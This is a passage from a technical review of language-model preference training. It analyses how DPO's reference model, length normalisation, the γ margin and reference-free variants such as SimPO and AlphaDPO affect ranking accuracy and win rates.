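The derivative with respect to m is σ(m) − p. It is zero only when m equals the reward gap, and this is the minimum because the loss is convex in m. The best policy margin is therefore Δ_ref + (reward gap)/β, as in RLHF, whatever the sign of Δ_ref or of the result. Chen and colleagues prove the same result for both objectives, with the reward gap written as log[α/(1 − α)], where α is the share of annotators who prefer y_w. Their theorem holds however the reference ranks the pair.

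The proof in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* reaches a different result because its two halves make different assumptions about the labels. The first half, which covers pairs that meet the condition, treats the RLHF optimum as the maximum-likelihood solution of the Bradley-Terry model, which requires some labels in each direction. The second half takes a pair that violates the condition, raises the policy's margin slightly above the RLHF optimum, and shows that the DPO loss falls. That is correct if every label for the pair favours y_w, but then a larger margin lowers the loss whether or not the pair meets the condition. So under either assumption, the condition doesn't determine whether DPO and RLHF share an optimum. They share one on every pair if the labels are in Bradley-Terry proportions, and on no pair if each has a single label, because the DPO loss then has no finite minimum.

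An appendix to the paper concedes part of this. It says that the substitution behind the DPO loss is valid whatever the sign of the optimal margin, and that the condition matters only for the equivalence of the two objectives. Its reason is that DPO keeps pushing Δ_θ upwards without limit, while RLHF stops at a value that may be negative. But a margin that grows without limit eventually puts the preferred response first. On this account, RLHF ends with the wrong ranking and DPO ends with the right one, which is the reverse of the failure the paper warns about. DPO's push may still become too weak to reach the right ranking in time, but that objection is premature satisfaction, which doesn't depend on the theorem.

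According to another appendix, the RLHF optimum also prefers the rejected response on pairs that violate the condition, but this is acceptable because the trade-off is explicit in RLHF, and a developer can respond by changing β or improving the reward model. DPO is said to hide the problem because its loss keeps falling. This is partly right, since the accuracy that training libraries log for DPO also hides the problem. But a developer can change β in DPO too, and can log the policy's own ranking accuracy without extra computation, because the trainer already computes Δ_θ. A developer who tracks only the average reward and the KL divergence in an RLHF run won't see a misranked pair either.

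The equivalence therefore holds, and the critics are better understood as objecting to the optimum that both methods share. It is harder to say how much that optimum matters. In the worked pair, it raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one by a factor of 22,000, but the preferred response is still less likely. A policy will almost never reproduce either response word for word, so which of the two is more likely matters less than whether probability moves towards better kinds of answer, which it does here. Chen and colleagues explicitly don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of a model's quality. In their experiments, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the policy was close to the reference, but moved in opposite directions once the policy was too far from it.

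### How many pairs violate the condition

Chen and colleagues also used their formula to calculate, for four preference-tuned models, how accurately the shared optimum would rank real pairs. The pairs came from the validation set of AlpacaFarm, for which they had the proportion of raters behind each preference. With the median of several values of β, the optimum would rank between 93% and 99% of pairs correctly, whereas the actual models ranked 40% to 42% correctly. If these estimates are right, nearly all of the shortfall arises because training stops far from the optimum, and the reference's effect on the optimum explains little of it.

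This is hard to reconcile with a violation rate of 45.5%. The models and datasets differ, but the likelier explanation is that both calculations depend on reward gaps that nobody can observe directly, and err in opposite directions. When all recorded raters agree, log[α/(1 − α)] and the optimal margin are both infinite, so the pair counts as correct regardless of the reference. With only a few raters per pair, they will often all agree by chance, even if a larger group would be divided. Chen and colleagues themselves warn against confusing one person's choice with a unanimous population.

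The reward gaps in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* look far too small. An average correction of 0.20 at β = 0.1 implies an average reward gap of 0.02. Under the Bradley-Terry model, only 50.5% of annotators would then choose the better response, and labels with so little agreement would be almost worthless for training. The small gap more likely reflects the scale of ArmoRM's scores, which need not match the Bradley-Terry scale.

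We can roughly estimate how much this matters by assuming that Δ_ref follows a normal distribution with the reported standard deviation of 46.69. The mean must be about +5 for 45.5% of pairs to violate the condition at a correction of 0.20. If all pairs had the same reward gap, the share violating the condition would be as follows.

| β | Reward gap 0.02 | Reward gap 1 | Reward gap 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
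| 0.1 | 45.5% | 37% | 23% |
| 0.05 | 45% | 30% | 8% |
| 0.01 | 44% | 1% | under 0.1% |

The real distribution is probably not normal, and real gaps vary from pair to pair, so these figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates. Still, with a gap of 1, the condition fails on more than a third of pairs at the default β of 0.1 and on almost none at 0.01.

### How much the shrinkage depends on β

The gradient weight depends just as strongly on β. At β = 0.01, the weight of the worked pair is 0.475, only slightly below its starting value of 0.5. The next table shows the weight when the ranking flips, for the worked pair and a pair whose reference margin is about one standard deviation below zero.

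| β | Weight at Δ_θ = 0 if Δ_ref = −20 | Weight at Δ_θ = 0 if Δ_ref = −47 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.009 |
| 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.38 |

Yuan and colleagues use β = 1 in their numerical example, which is ten times the usual default and a hundred times the lower of the two values in their experiments. With the same margins and β = 0.1, the weight would be 0.45 instead of 0.12. Their margins of −3 and −1 are very small compared with the measured ones, however, so a realistic pair can get just as low a weight at β = 0.1.

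*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* also interprets DPO as a ranking loss with Δ_ref as the target margin. This interpretation is exact only in the limit of very large β, where the loss becomes flat as soon as Δ_θ passes Δ_ref. When β times the difference in margins is small, the loss is close to the straight line log 2 − β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref)/2. Its gradient then pushes Δ_θ up almost equally hard on every pair, and the push doesn't stop at Δ_ref or any other target. At β = 0.01, DPO is much closer to this linear case for most pairs.

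The reference still matters when β is low. At β = 0.01, Yuan and colleagues trained two policies from the same SFT checkpoint of Llama-3-8B with the same settings. Standard DPO reached a ranking accuracy of 55.9% on held-out pairs, and a variant that replaces negative reference margins with zero reached 60.4%. The size of the margins makes such an effect plausible. For a pair with a reference margin of −47, the replacement raises the initial weight from 0.5 to 0.62, even at this β. Such a low β also weakens the penalty on every pair that the reference ranks correctly.

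### Length or quality?

Each token makes the log-probability of a response more negative, so a longer response usually has a lower one than a shorter response, even if the reference finds each of its tokens equally predictable. Write n_w and n_l for the numbers of tokens in the two responses and a_w and a_l for their average log-probabilities per token. The reference margin then splits exactly into two parts:

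Δ_ref = (n_w + n_l)/2 · (a_w − a_l) + (a_w + a_l)/2 · (n_w − n_l).

The first part compares the responses token by token, and the second comes from the difference in length. If both responses average −0.5 per token and the preferred one is 40 tokens longer, the first part is zero and the second is −20. Length alone therefore produces the same margin as in the worked pair. A difference of 94 tokens, which is not unusual among answers several hundred tokens long, would give −47.

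Chen and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that preferred responses tend to be longer. They therefore calculated ranking accuracy on AlpacaFarm using both summed and per-token average log-probabilities.

| Model | Summed | Per token |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 54% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 53% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 54% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 53% |

All four models ordered fewer than 50% of pairs correctly with summed log-probabilities and slightly more than 50% with averaged ones. Length thus seems to explain why the models did worse than chance, but it doesn't explain why they still got 46% to 47% of pairs wrong after averaging. These are preference-tuned models, not the references that DPO started from. However, the SFT models of Liu, Liu and Cohan were also below 50% on UltraFeedback, at around 44%, and length may well be the reason there too.

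Dividing by length has its own problems. A language model generates text according to its summed log-probabilities, and Chen and colleagues note that nobody knows how to sample from the averaged ones, so accuracy measured with averages may be a poor guide to the model's behaviour. It can also overcorrect, because later tokens have more context and are often easier to predict.

Yuan and colleagues measure summed log-probabilities. This matters most for their strongest reference, which was trained with SimPO, because SimPO uses the average log-probability per token. A policy could satisfy the SimPO loss on a pair and still have a negative summed margin because the preferred response is longer. The 45% of pairs that stayed pessimistic is therefore not a reliable measure of how many preferences SimPO failed to teach. A histogram of per-token margins for the same three models would help settle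 this.

In standard DPO, the gradient weight depends on the margin and not on its cause, so a margin of −20 slows the correction of a pair equally whether it comes from length or from unlikely wording. The cause does matter when choosing a remedy. If most of the margin comes from length, a length-normalised loss such as the one in Tulu 3 addresses the problem directly, while a different reference model may not, because its log-probabilities also fall with length. Ignoring the negative margins can also push the policy towards longer answers, because it gives extra weight to pairs in which the preferred response is longer.

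### When the label is wrong

All these measurements count any disagreement between the reference and the label as the reference's mistake, but the annotator may be the one who is wrong. At a reward gap of 1, annotators choose the worse response 27% of the time.

Suppose a reference ranks the better response first on 60% of pairs, the labels are right on 73%, and the two kinds of error are independent. The reference then agrees with the label on 0.6 × 0.73 + 0.4 × 0.27 = 55% of pairs. The other 45% look pessimistic, a share similar to those measured in the two Llama-3 studies. In more than a third of those pairs, the reference is right and the label is wrong. The labels in these datasets come from GPT-4 or a reward model. Their true error rate is unknown, and they may contain systematic errors that this calculation ignores. But the example shows that measured ranking accuracy can understate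 how often a reference ranks the better response first.

Premature satisfaction is useful when a pair's label is wrong. The policy starts out favoring the better response, and training on the wrong label pushes it toward the worse one. The falling gradient weight slows this damage before the order reverses. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their remedy may amplify label noise compared with DPO, because it keeps the training signal strong on every pessimistic pair, and that it assumes generally reliable labels.

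Whether the reference does more harm than good on pessimistic pairs therefore depends on how many of them are labelled correctly. None of the measurements separates the correctly labelled pairs from the mislabelled ones. That would require several independent judgements of each pair, ideally including pairs whose responses are similar in length.

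## The case for a uniform reference or none

If the reference ranks the pairs little better than chance, a developer can leave its margins out of the loss by using a uniform reference. A uniform reference gives every response the same probability, so Δ_ref is 0 on every pair and the loss becomes −log σ(βΔ_θ). This loss needs no second model, so using a uniform reference is the same as using none. Most methods known as reference-free also add something else to the loss, and their results depend heavily on what they add.

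### From KL penalty to entropy bonus

Suppose a prompt has N possible responses and the uniform reference U gives each a probability of 1/N. The KL divergence in the RLHF objective is then

KL(π_θ ‖ U) = log N − H(π_θ).

Here H is the policy's entropy, the average of −log π_θ(y|x) over the responses it generates. Entropy is zero for a policy that always gives the same response, and it grows as the policy spreads its probability over more of them. Since log N is a constant, the objective becomes

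average reward + β · H(π_θ).

Reinforcement learning researchers have long studied this objective as maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. It discourages the policy from becoming too deterministic, and β sets how much reward a given amount of randomness is worth.

Liu and colleagues prove that the reference-free loss follows from this objective by the same steps that derive DPO from the KL-penalised one, with π_ref left out. For a given reward, the optimal policy is p*(y|x) = exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x). Z(x) cancels as it does in DPO, which leaves the reference-free loss. They also show that dropping the reference doesn't limit the preferences that a policy can learn.

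For the worked pair, the argument of σ in the loss is now 0.1 × (−10) = −1, so the gradient weight is σ(1) = 0.73 instead of 0.27. The optimal margin is 0 + 1/0.1 = +10 instead of −10. The optimum ranks the better response first at any β, and the weight stays above one half until the policy has the labelled order right, which rules out premature satisfaction. However, the reference no longer reduces the weight on mislabelled pairs, which also stays above one half until the policy has learned the wrong order.

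The formula for p* also shows a drawback of the uniform reference, because exp(r/β) favours fluent text only if the reward does. With the SFT model as reference and β = 0.1, the garbled reply in the earlier example needed a reward 10 higher than the fluent one to become equally likely. With a uniform reference, the two replies are equally likely as soon as their rewards are equal. There are also vastly more garbled texts than fluent ones. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about e^2075 sequences of 200 tokens. If e^200 of them are fluent, then at β = 0.1 their reward has to be almost 190 higher for them to hold half of the probability. No set of comparisons could establish a gap of that size, since annotators are already practically unanimous at a gap of 10.

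A uniform reference over responses also favours long ones. Every extra token multiplies the number of possible responses by 32,000, so almost all of them have the maximum permitted length. Without a maximum, there would be infinitely many responses, and no uniform distribution over them would exist.

In practice, training ends far from this optimum. The policy still starts from the SFT model, and it stays fluent because training stops before it moves too far. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) measured the KL divergence from the SFT model in runs without any penalty and found it reasonably small. They attribute this to a small learning rate, varied preference data and the ability of large language models to learn new things without forgetting old ones. They also acknowledge that a policy could in principle reach a low loss while its output degenerates.

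### What the reference-free methods add

The table shows the losses of three methods. Each loss has a term that compares the two responses, and two also have a term that raises the probability of the preferred one. a_w and a_l are the policy's average log-probabilities per token for the two responses, and the constant λ sets the balance between the terms.

| Method | Comparison term | Likelihood term |
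|---|---|---|
| CPO | −log σ(βΔ_θ) | −λ log π_θ(y_w∣x) |
| ORPO | −λ log σ(difference in log-odds) | −a_w |
| SimPO | −log σ(βa_w − βa_l − γ) | none |

Contrastive preference optimization (CPO), which Haoran Xu and colleagues proposed in 2024 for machine translation, uses the uniform-reference loss unchanged and adds a likelihood term, the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on the preferred responses. On average over the data, minimising this term is the same as minimising the KL divergence from the distribution of preferred responses to the policy. CPO thus uses the preferred responses in place of a reference model to pull the policy back if it drifts away from them.

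ORPO relies on the same pull but compares odds instead of probabilities. It converts the average log-probability per token, a, into a probability, p = exp(a), and calculates the odds, p/(1 − p). For example, an average log-probability of −0.5 gives p = 0.61 and odds of 1.54. ORPO can train a pretrained model directly, without a separate SFT stage, but Meng and colleagues got better results starting from an SFT checkpoint.

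SimPO has no likelihood term. It replaces the sum of a response's log-probabilities with their average and adds a target margin γ, so the loss becomes small only when the preferred response's score is higher by at least γ. Meng and colleagues argue that the average better matches the quantity that guides generation. They recommend a β between 2.0 and 2.5. For two 200-token responses, β = 2 is equivalent to β = 0.01 in a loss with summed log-probabilities, the value at which Liu and colleagues found the best DPO result on Mistral 7B.

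The target can require a large policy margin. In one setting, Meng and colleagues used β = 2 and γ = 1.6, so a pair reaches the target when the chosen response's average log-probability per token is 0.8 higher than the rejected response's. For two 200-token responses, that is a policy margin of 160. If both responses in the worked pair were this long, the pair's weight would be σ(1.7) = 0.85, and the policy's margin would be 170 below the target, though it is 10 above the reference's.

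The same group also added a likelihood term to SimPO. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its LC win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 53.7% to 41.4%, but its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, rose from 55.7% to 64.1%. The model had scored 68.7% on GSM8K before preference training. The likelihood term evidently preserves abilities that the comparisons don't cover, but makes chat quality much worse.

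KTO learns from single responses labelled good or bad, and its standard loss uses a reference. It compares β log[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] with a baseline equal to β times the KL divergence between policy and reference. If the reference is uniform, the log N terms in both quantities cancel, leaving β(log π_θ(y|x) + H(π_θ)). Since −H is the policy's average log-probability on its own responses, this reference-free KTO would score a labelled response by how probable it is relative to what the policy typically writes. The entropy stays in this loss, but it cancels in the paired methods because they use only the difference between two responses' scores.

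Omitting the reference also saves computation. On eight H100 GPUs, Meng and colleagues measured about 20% less run time and 10% less memory for SimPO than for an ordinary DPO implementation. The time saving is close to what one would expect if a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, because training the policy then takes three units of work and the reference's forward pass adds a fourth. But DPO doesn't have to keep both models in memory at once. Meng and colleagues note that it can match SimPO's memory use if the reference's calculations run separately, as in Ai2's script. A developer who stores the reference's log-probabilities also computes them only once, however many epochs or values of β follow, so these savings are a weak reason to drop the reference.

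### Where γ comes from

SimPO's results would be evidence for a uniform reference if SimPO were a special case of DPO, as Wu and colleagues claim, but their theorem is wrong. It states that replacing π_ref with a uniform distribution U over the vocabulary produces the SimPO loss, where γ is the constant β(log U(y_w|x) − log U(y_l|x)). No reading of "uniform" makes that expression a positive constant.

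If U is uniform over whole responses, then log U(y_w|x) and log U(y_l|x) are equal and γ is 0.

If U is uniform over tokens, each token has probability 1/V, where V is the size of the vocabulary. A response of n tokens then has a log-probability of −n log V, and the reference margin is (n_l − n_w) log V, which varies from pair to pair. With V = 32,000, it is −415 when the preferred response is 40 tokens longer and +415 when it is 40 tokens shorter. At β = 0.1, the gradient weight would be almost 0 when the preferred response is longer and almost 1 when it is shorter, so the policy would learn mostly from pairs in which the shorter response won. Dividing by length removes this distortion, but each response then has an average of −log V, so the two averages cancel and γ is 0 again.

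A positive γ in this formula means the reference gives the preferred response the higher probability in every pair. No fixed distribution can do that if annotators disagree about a pair, because each response is preferred under some of the labels, and the reference would have to change with the label.

Wu and colleagues address the problem in a remark after the theorem. They argue that the winning and losing responses come from the same policy but have different selection probabilities because a reward model scores them, and that these probabilities depend on the relative scores, not on the underlying uniform distribution. This is true of the probability that a response wins the comparison, but the theorem defines γ using the probability of the response under U. If U were the probability of winning, it would not be uniform, and its log-ratio would depend on the reward gap instead of being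 the same for all pairs.

The theorem therefore holds only for γ = 0, where SimPO is length-normalised DPO with a uniform reference. The experiments in the same paper don't test that case. The uniform-reference row in its ablation table has the same AlpacaEval 2 scores as SimPO, 55.6% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 30.2% for Mistral-7B-Instruct, so those runs presumably included γ.

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, derive SimPO from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning and are more careful about what the derivation covers. They describe both γ and length normalisation as practical additions that don't follow from it. For length normalisation this may be too modest. Suppose the entropy bonus for a response is −(β/|y|) log π_θ(y|x), where |y| is its number of tokens. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

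r(x, y) = (β/|y|) log π_θ(y|x) + β/|y| + a constant for the prompt.

The constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, leaving the SimPO loss with γ = 0, except for a term β(1/n_w − 1/n_l) inside σ. With β = 2, n_w = 240 tokens and n_l = 200 tokens, this term is about −0.002, which is negligible. A length-normalised entropy bonus therefore leads almost exactly to a length-normalised loss, but this derivation does not produce γ.

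The γ term exaggerates preferences. For a pair with a true reward gap of 1, whose data contain both labels in Bradley-Terry proportions, the loss without γ is lowest when the policy's own reward gap is also 1. With γ = 1.6, the minimum moves to about 2.2. Meng and colleagues observed that a larger γ kept improving the accuracy of the learned reward on held-out pairs, but the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose at first and then fell. Larger values also lowered the probability of the preferred responses. Çağatan and Akgün see γ as a fixed stand-in for DPO's reference margin, but that margin is negative on close to half of the pairs, whereas γ requires extra separation on all of them.

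### Removing only the reference

Comparisons between SimPO and DPO change several things at once. Liu and colleagues instead removed the reference without adding anything, training the Mistral 7B SFT model on UltraFeedback with and without it. They also tried using the SFT model, without the prompt, as the reference. The table shows the best result for each choice of reference over several values of β.

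| Reference | β | LC win rate | Ranking accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model (DPO) | 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 359.4 |
| SFT model without the prompt | 0.01 | 13.63 | 60.2% | 389.3 |
| None | 100 | 12.84 | 69.7% | 744.5 |
| (Before preference training) | – | 7.57 | 43.5% | 205.0 |

Training without a reference still gained 5.3 points, compared with 8.7 for DPO. ORPO scored 14.7 in a comparable setting, which is between the two methods' scores, so its additions may recover some of the difference. DPO scored 3.4 points higher than training without a reference, a little under two standard errors if the scores are treated as independent. This favours using a reference, but one pair of runs on one model isn't conclusive, and DPO at β = 0.1 had scored only 14.03.

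The best β without a reference was 10,000 times as large as with one. Liu and colleagues suggest that the higher entropy helps prevent degeneration. The shape of the loss offers a more concrete explanation. At β = 100, a reward gap of 1 corresponds to an optimal margin of 0.01. A wrongly ordered pair with Δ_θ = −10 has a weight of almost 1, and the weight falls below 0.01 once Δ_θ exceeds 0.05. Training thus corrects the order of a pair and then has little further effect on it, which limits how far the policy moves. This would also explain why the policy's ranking accuracy was the highest of the three, even though its win rate was the lowest.

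The models trained without a reference wrote responses more than three and a half times as long as the SFT model's. The cause seems to be how they handled the end-of-sequence token. Averaged over several values of β, they gave this token more extreme probabilities than the DPO models did, but distinguished less between preferred and rejected responses when assigning them. As a result, they were generally worse at ending their responses. When asked for a flatbread recipe, for example, the reference-free model gave a longer and more elaborate answer than the DPO model, with a long list of toppings.

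A reference that doesn't depend on the prompt prevented most of this. Liu and colleagues derived it by using p(x|y), the probability of the prompt given the response, as the reward. By Bayes' theorem, this is proportional to π_θ(y|x)/p(y), so the unconditional probability p(y) replaces the reference in the loss. Such a reference contains no information about whether a response answers the question, yet the outputs were only 8% longer than DPO's. Much of the reference's effect on length therefore seems to come from properties of the text alone, so a correction that takes less compute might work as well.

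SimPO's length normalisation is one such correction. Meng and colleagues removed it and γ from SimPO, one at a time, and added them to DPO the same way. Together, these runs let us compare the SFT reference with no reference while keeping the rest of the loss the same. Mistral-Base is an SFT model trained on UltraFeedback's original responses. Mistral-Instruct is the more capable Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, trained on pairs of its own responses ranked by a small reward model. The figures are LC win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

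| Loss | Mistral-Base: SFT reference | Mistral-Base: none | Mistral-Instruct: SFT reference | Mistral-Instruct: none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed log-probabilities, with γ | 15.2 | 11.9 | 23.0 | 19.1 |
| Average per token, γ = 0 | 21.0 | 16.8 | 21.7 | 30.9 |
| Average per token, with γ (SimPO) | – | 21.5 | – | 32.1 |

Without length normalisation, the reference improved both models by 3 to 4 points, much as in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. With length normalisation, the reference still improved Mistral-Base by 4.2 points but made Mistral-Instruct 9.2 points worse.

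On Mistral-Base, length normalisation alone raised DPO's score from 15.1 to 21.0, nearly level with SimPO, so the missing reference doesn't explain SimPO's success. Meng and colleagues note that preferred responses in this dataset tend to be longer, which leaves more length bias to correct. SimPO also depended heavily on γ in this setting, scoring 4.7 points lower without it. Plausibly, γ compensated for the lack of a reference.

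The Mistral-Instruct results are the better evidence for using no reference. Even with γ = 0, the length-normalised reference-free loss scored 30.9, against 26.8 for ordinary DPO. The table's 9.2-point gap between that loss and length-normalised DPO is less convincing, because normalisation made DPO 5.1 points worse. Meng and colleagues explain that normalisation doesn't help on these data because the two responses have similar lengths, but that doesn't explain why it lowered the score so much. A badly chosen β might explain the drop, since length normalisation requires a much larger β, and the appendix with these results doesn't give the value they used.

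Without a reference, length normalisation is essential. Removing it lowered SimPO's score by 9.6 points on Mistral-Base and 13.0 on Mistral-Instruct, and Meng and colleagues found long, repetitive passages in the output. Longer responses can't fully explain the drop, though, because on AlpacaEval 2 removing it made Mistral-Base's responses 26% longer but Mistral-Instruct's 6% shorter.

Subtracting the reference's log-probability, as DPO does, removes some of the effect of length, because a long response has a low log-probability under both the policy and the reference. Dividing by the number of tokens, as SimPO does, removes more of it. On held-out data, the rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability was 0.82 for SimPO without length normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for standard SimPO.

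### Entropy in online training

DPO and SimPO learn offline, from a fixed set of responses. In online training, the policy generates new responses and a reward model scores them, so the policy can find text that the reward model scores too highly. This makes online training a harder test of the entropy bonus. Çağatan and Akgün ran this test by training Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They compared the usual KL penalty with a length-normalised entropy bonus under the same reinforcement learning algorithm, and used GPT-4o-mini to judge the summaries against human-written ones.

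The KL penalty worked at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. With the entropy bonus, training at that rate led to overoptimisation, in which the reward model's scores rise while quality falls. At 10⁻⁷, the 1B model trained stably and improved on its SFT version, but it did about as well with an entropy coefficient of zero, so the bonus did not explain its stability. The 2.8B model failed to beat its SFT version at any of the six coefficients, even at half that rate. The 6.9B model was stable at 10⁻⁷ and overoptimised at 10⁻⁶.

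Çağatan and Akgün attribute the difference to the lack of a restoring force. As the policy moves away from the SFT model, the KL penalty grows and pulls it back. An entropy bonus does the opposite for unlikely text, because it grows as the probability of a response falls. In their runs, the bonus grew when training went wrong and shrank when training stayed stable. Restricting each update more tightly didn't rescue the 2.8B model.

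Reversing the sign, so that the policy was rewarded for low entropy, stabilised the 1B model at the higher learning rate and gave win rates close to those of the KL penalty. This suggests that the entropy bonus itself contributed to the failure. But no coefficient worked for the 2.8B model, so penalising entropy is not a general substitute for a reference either.

The comparison has weaknesses. Each configuration ran only once, and Çağatan and Akgün acknowledge that the odd behaviour of the 2.8B model could be partly chance. They also divided the entropy term, but not the KL penalty, by the response length, so the two terms differed in strength. For a summary of 53 tokens, the maximum length, the largest entropy coefficient of 0.5 amounts to less than 0.01 per unit of log-probability, while the KL coefficient was 0.05. A stronger entropy bonus would hardly have helped, though, because it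 would have rewarded random text even more. The more basic difference is that only the KL penalty contains information about good writing, because it keeps the policy close to a model that writes well.

An offline dataset supplies some of that information, but it doesn't remove the danger. When Çağatan and Akgün trained the 1B model offline with SimPO, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which suits DPO on this task, led to overoptimisation at every γ they tried, including 0, and larger margins made it worse. At 2 × 10⁻⁷, SimPO performed well. Meng and colleagues saw a milder form of this trade-off with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where a higher learning rate improved chat performance but made the model forget mathematics and general knowledge. Without a reference in the loss, keeping the policy near its starting point depends largely on the learning rate, which, unlike a KL penalty, restrains useful and harmful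 changes alike.

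## References computed for each pair

A uniform reference removes the SFT model's mistakes from the loss, along with whatever that model learned about good answers. Using the SFT model as the reference keeps both. Several researchers want something in between, with a reference margin that depends on the pair. Wu and colleagues doubt that the SFT model can distinguish the two responses in a pair. They also object to SimPO, because its constant γ doesn't account for differences between pairs and dropping the reference discards potentially useful knowledge about language. Yuan and colleagues would keep the SFT model's margin where it agrees with the label and ignore it elsewhere.

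Both groups report better results than DPO and SimPO. But their methods treat the pairs quite differently, and one does nearly the opposite of what its description suggests.

### How AlphaDPO builds its reference

Wu and colleagues call their method AlphaDPO. It has a policy-derived reference, which combines a uniform distribution U with the ratio between the policy and the SFT model:

π̂_ref(y|x) ∝ U(y|x) · [π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]^α.

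The exponent α is a small positive number. At α = 0, π̂_ref is the uniform reference. For larger α, it favours the responses that training has made more likely. The ratio is the one inside DPO's implicit reward, which ranked pairs far better than the SFT model did in the experiments by Liu, Liu and Cohan. A reference built from this ratio should therefore meet Wu and colleagues' first requirement, that the reference should help to tell the two responses apart.

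On a single pair, the margin of π̂_ref is α(Δ_θ − Δ_ref). For the worked pair with α = 0.1, this is +1, whereas the SFT model's margin is −20. Substituting π̂_ref into the DPO loss gives

−log σ(βΔ_θ − γ − αM), where M = β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref).

Here γ is a separate setting, as in SimPO, and doesn't come from the uniform distribution.

Three changes turn this into the final loss. A stop-gradient, written sg, makes the training software treat γ + αM as a fixed number when it computes the gradient, although M depends on the policy. Next, the method subtracts the mean of M over the training data and divides by its standard deviation, which gives the normalised margin M*. Finally, the policy's summed log-probabilities become averages per token, as in SimPO. The result is

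−log σ(βa_w − βa_l − sg[γ + αM*]).

M is zero on every pair at the start, when the policy and the SFT model are the same, and becomes positive on most pairs as training succeeds. Without normalisation, M would therefore raise the average target as well as change the differences between pairs. The normalised version, M*, has an average of zero, so it raises the target on pairs where the policy has moved more than average towards the label and lowers it on the others.

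### The sign of the reference margin

Before normalisation, the argument of σ in the AlphaDPO loss is

β[(1 − α)Δ_θ + αΔ_ref] − γ.

Δ_ref has a minus sign in DPO, so for a given policy margin, a pair that the SFT model ranks correctly gets more weight in DPO and less in AlphaDPO. With β = 0.1 and γ = 0, the worked pair (Δ_θ = −10, Δ_ref = −20) has a weight of 0.27 in DPO and 0.75 in AlphaDPO with α = 0.1. If Δ_ref were +20 instead, the weight would rise to 0.95 in DPO and fall to 0.67 in AlphaDPO. A uniform reference would give the pair a weight of 0.73.

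Wu and colleagues describe α as moving between SimPO at 0 and DPO at 1. Setting α = 0 does give SimPO, apart from the origin of γ. But at α = 1 the argument is βΔ_ref − γ, which doesn't include the policy's margin, Δ_θ. With the stop-gradient, training would still raise Δ_θ, but each pair would keep the same weight however much the policy had learned. No value of α gives DPO, because the coefficients of Δ_θ and Δ_ref add up to 1 in AlphaDPO and to 0 in DPO.

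The reversed sign also affects what the method would ideally learn. If the policy is optimal for its own implicit reference, then

π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(−α/(1−α)) · exp(r(x, y)/((1 − α)β)).

The exponent on the SFT model is negative, so among equally rewarded responses, this policy favours those that are less likely under the SFT model. In the earlier example, the garbled reply's log-probability under the SFT model is 100 lower than the fluent one's. With α = 0.1 and equal rewards, the optimal policy makes the garbled reply about 67,000 times as likely as the fluent one. As with the uniform reference, real training ends far from this optimum, and the normalised loss has no such simple solution. But the formula shows that AlphaDPO does not restore the SFT model's protection against bad text.

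In practice, the effect on each pair is small. With an α of 0.2, the largest in the final settings, a pair whose M is two standard deviations above average has its target raised by 0.4, which changes its gradient weight by at most 0.1. With the α of 0.05 used for Mistral-7B-Instruct, the change is at most 0.025. AlphaDPO is best understood as SimPO with slightly more weight on pairs that the policy is already learning quickly.

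Wu and colleagues defend this shift in an appendix. SimPO gives the most weight to pairs that the policy ranks wrongly, which amplifies the error if the label is wrong. AlphaDPO's extra term is supposed to increase the weight where the reward estimate is accurate. But M measures only how far the policy has moved towards the label, so it will also be high for a wrong label that the policy has learned well. The defence therefore works only if wrong labels are harder to learn than right ones.

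### What the ablations show

Wu and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and tried simpler implicit references. The table gives LC win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, both trained on pairs of their own responses.

| Version | Llama-3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform reference with γ (SimPO) | 55.6 | 30.2 |
| Full AlphaDPO | 58.7 | 32.3 |
| AlphaDPO without normalising M | 56.5 | 32.1 |
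| AlphaDPO without the stop-gradient | 2.7 | 27.2 |
| AlphaDPO with γ = 0 | 51.2 | 31.9 |
| Reference U · π_θ^α | 57.2 | 31.6 |
| Reference U · π_ref^α | 56.3 | 28.6 |
| Reference U · (1/π_ref)^α | 56.3 | 32.2 |

The last two rows are a direct test of the sign. The reference U · π_ref^α subtracts a fraction of the SFT model's margin, as DPO would, and its inverse adds that fraction. On Mistral, the inverse scored 3.6 points higher and came within 0.1 of the full method. On Llama-3, the two references tied. Subtracting the SFT margin made Mistral worse than using no reference, and Llama-3 slightly better. Longer answers don't seem to explain the gap on Mistral, because it is only 2.2 points in the raw win rate, which isn't corrected for length.

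The version with π_θ^α needs no second model, yet it achieved about half of AlphaDPO's gain over SimPO on Llama-3 and two thirds on Mistral. On Llama-3, the constant γ mattered much more than the adaptive term. Setting γ to zero lowered the score by 7.5 points, while the whole adaptive term added 3.1. Normalisation mattered most on Arena-Hard, where leaving it out lowered Llama-3's win rate from 35.7% to 27.7%, below SimPO's 33.6%.

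The algebra suggests that something other than a changing reference caused the collapse to 2.7 without the stop-gradient, so the collapse is not strong evidence that the reference must stay fixed during each update. In the loss before normalisation, letting the gradient pass through π̂_ref would only multiply the gradient by 1 − α. At α = 0.2, that amounts to a 20% cut in the learning rate, which could hardly destroy a model.

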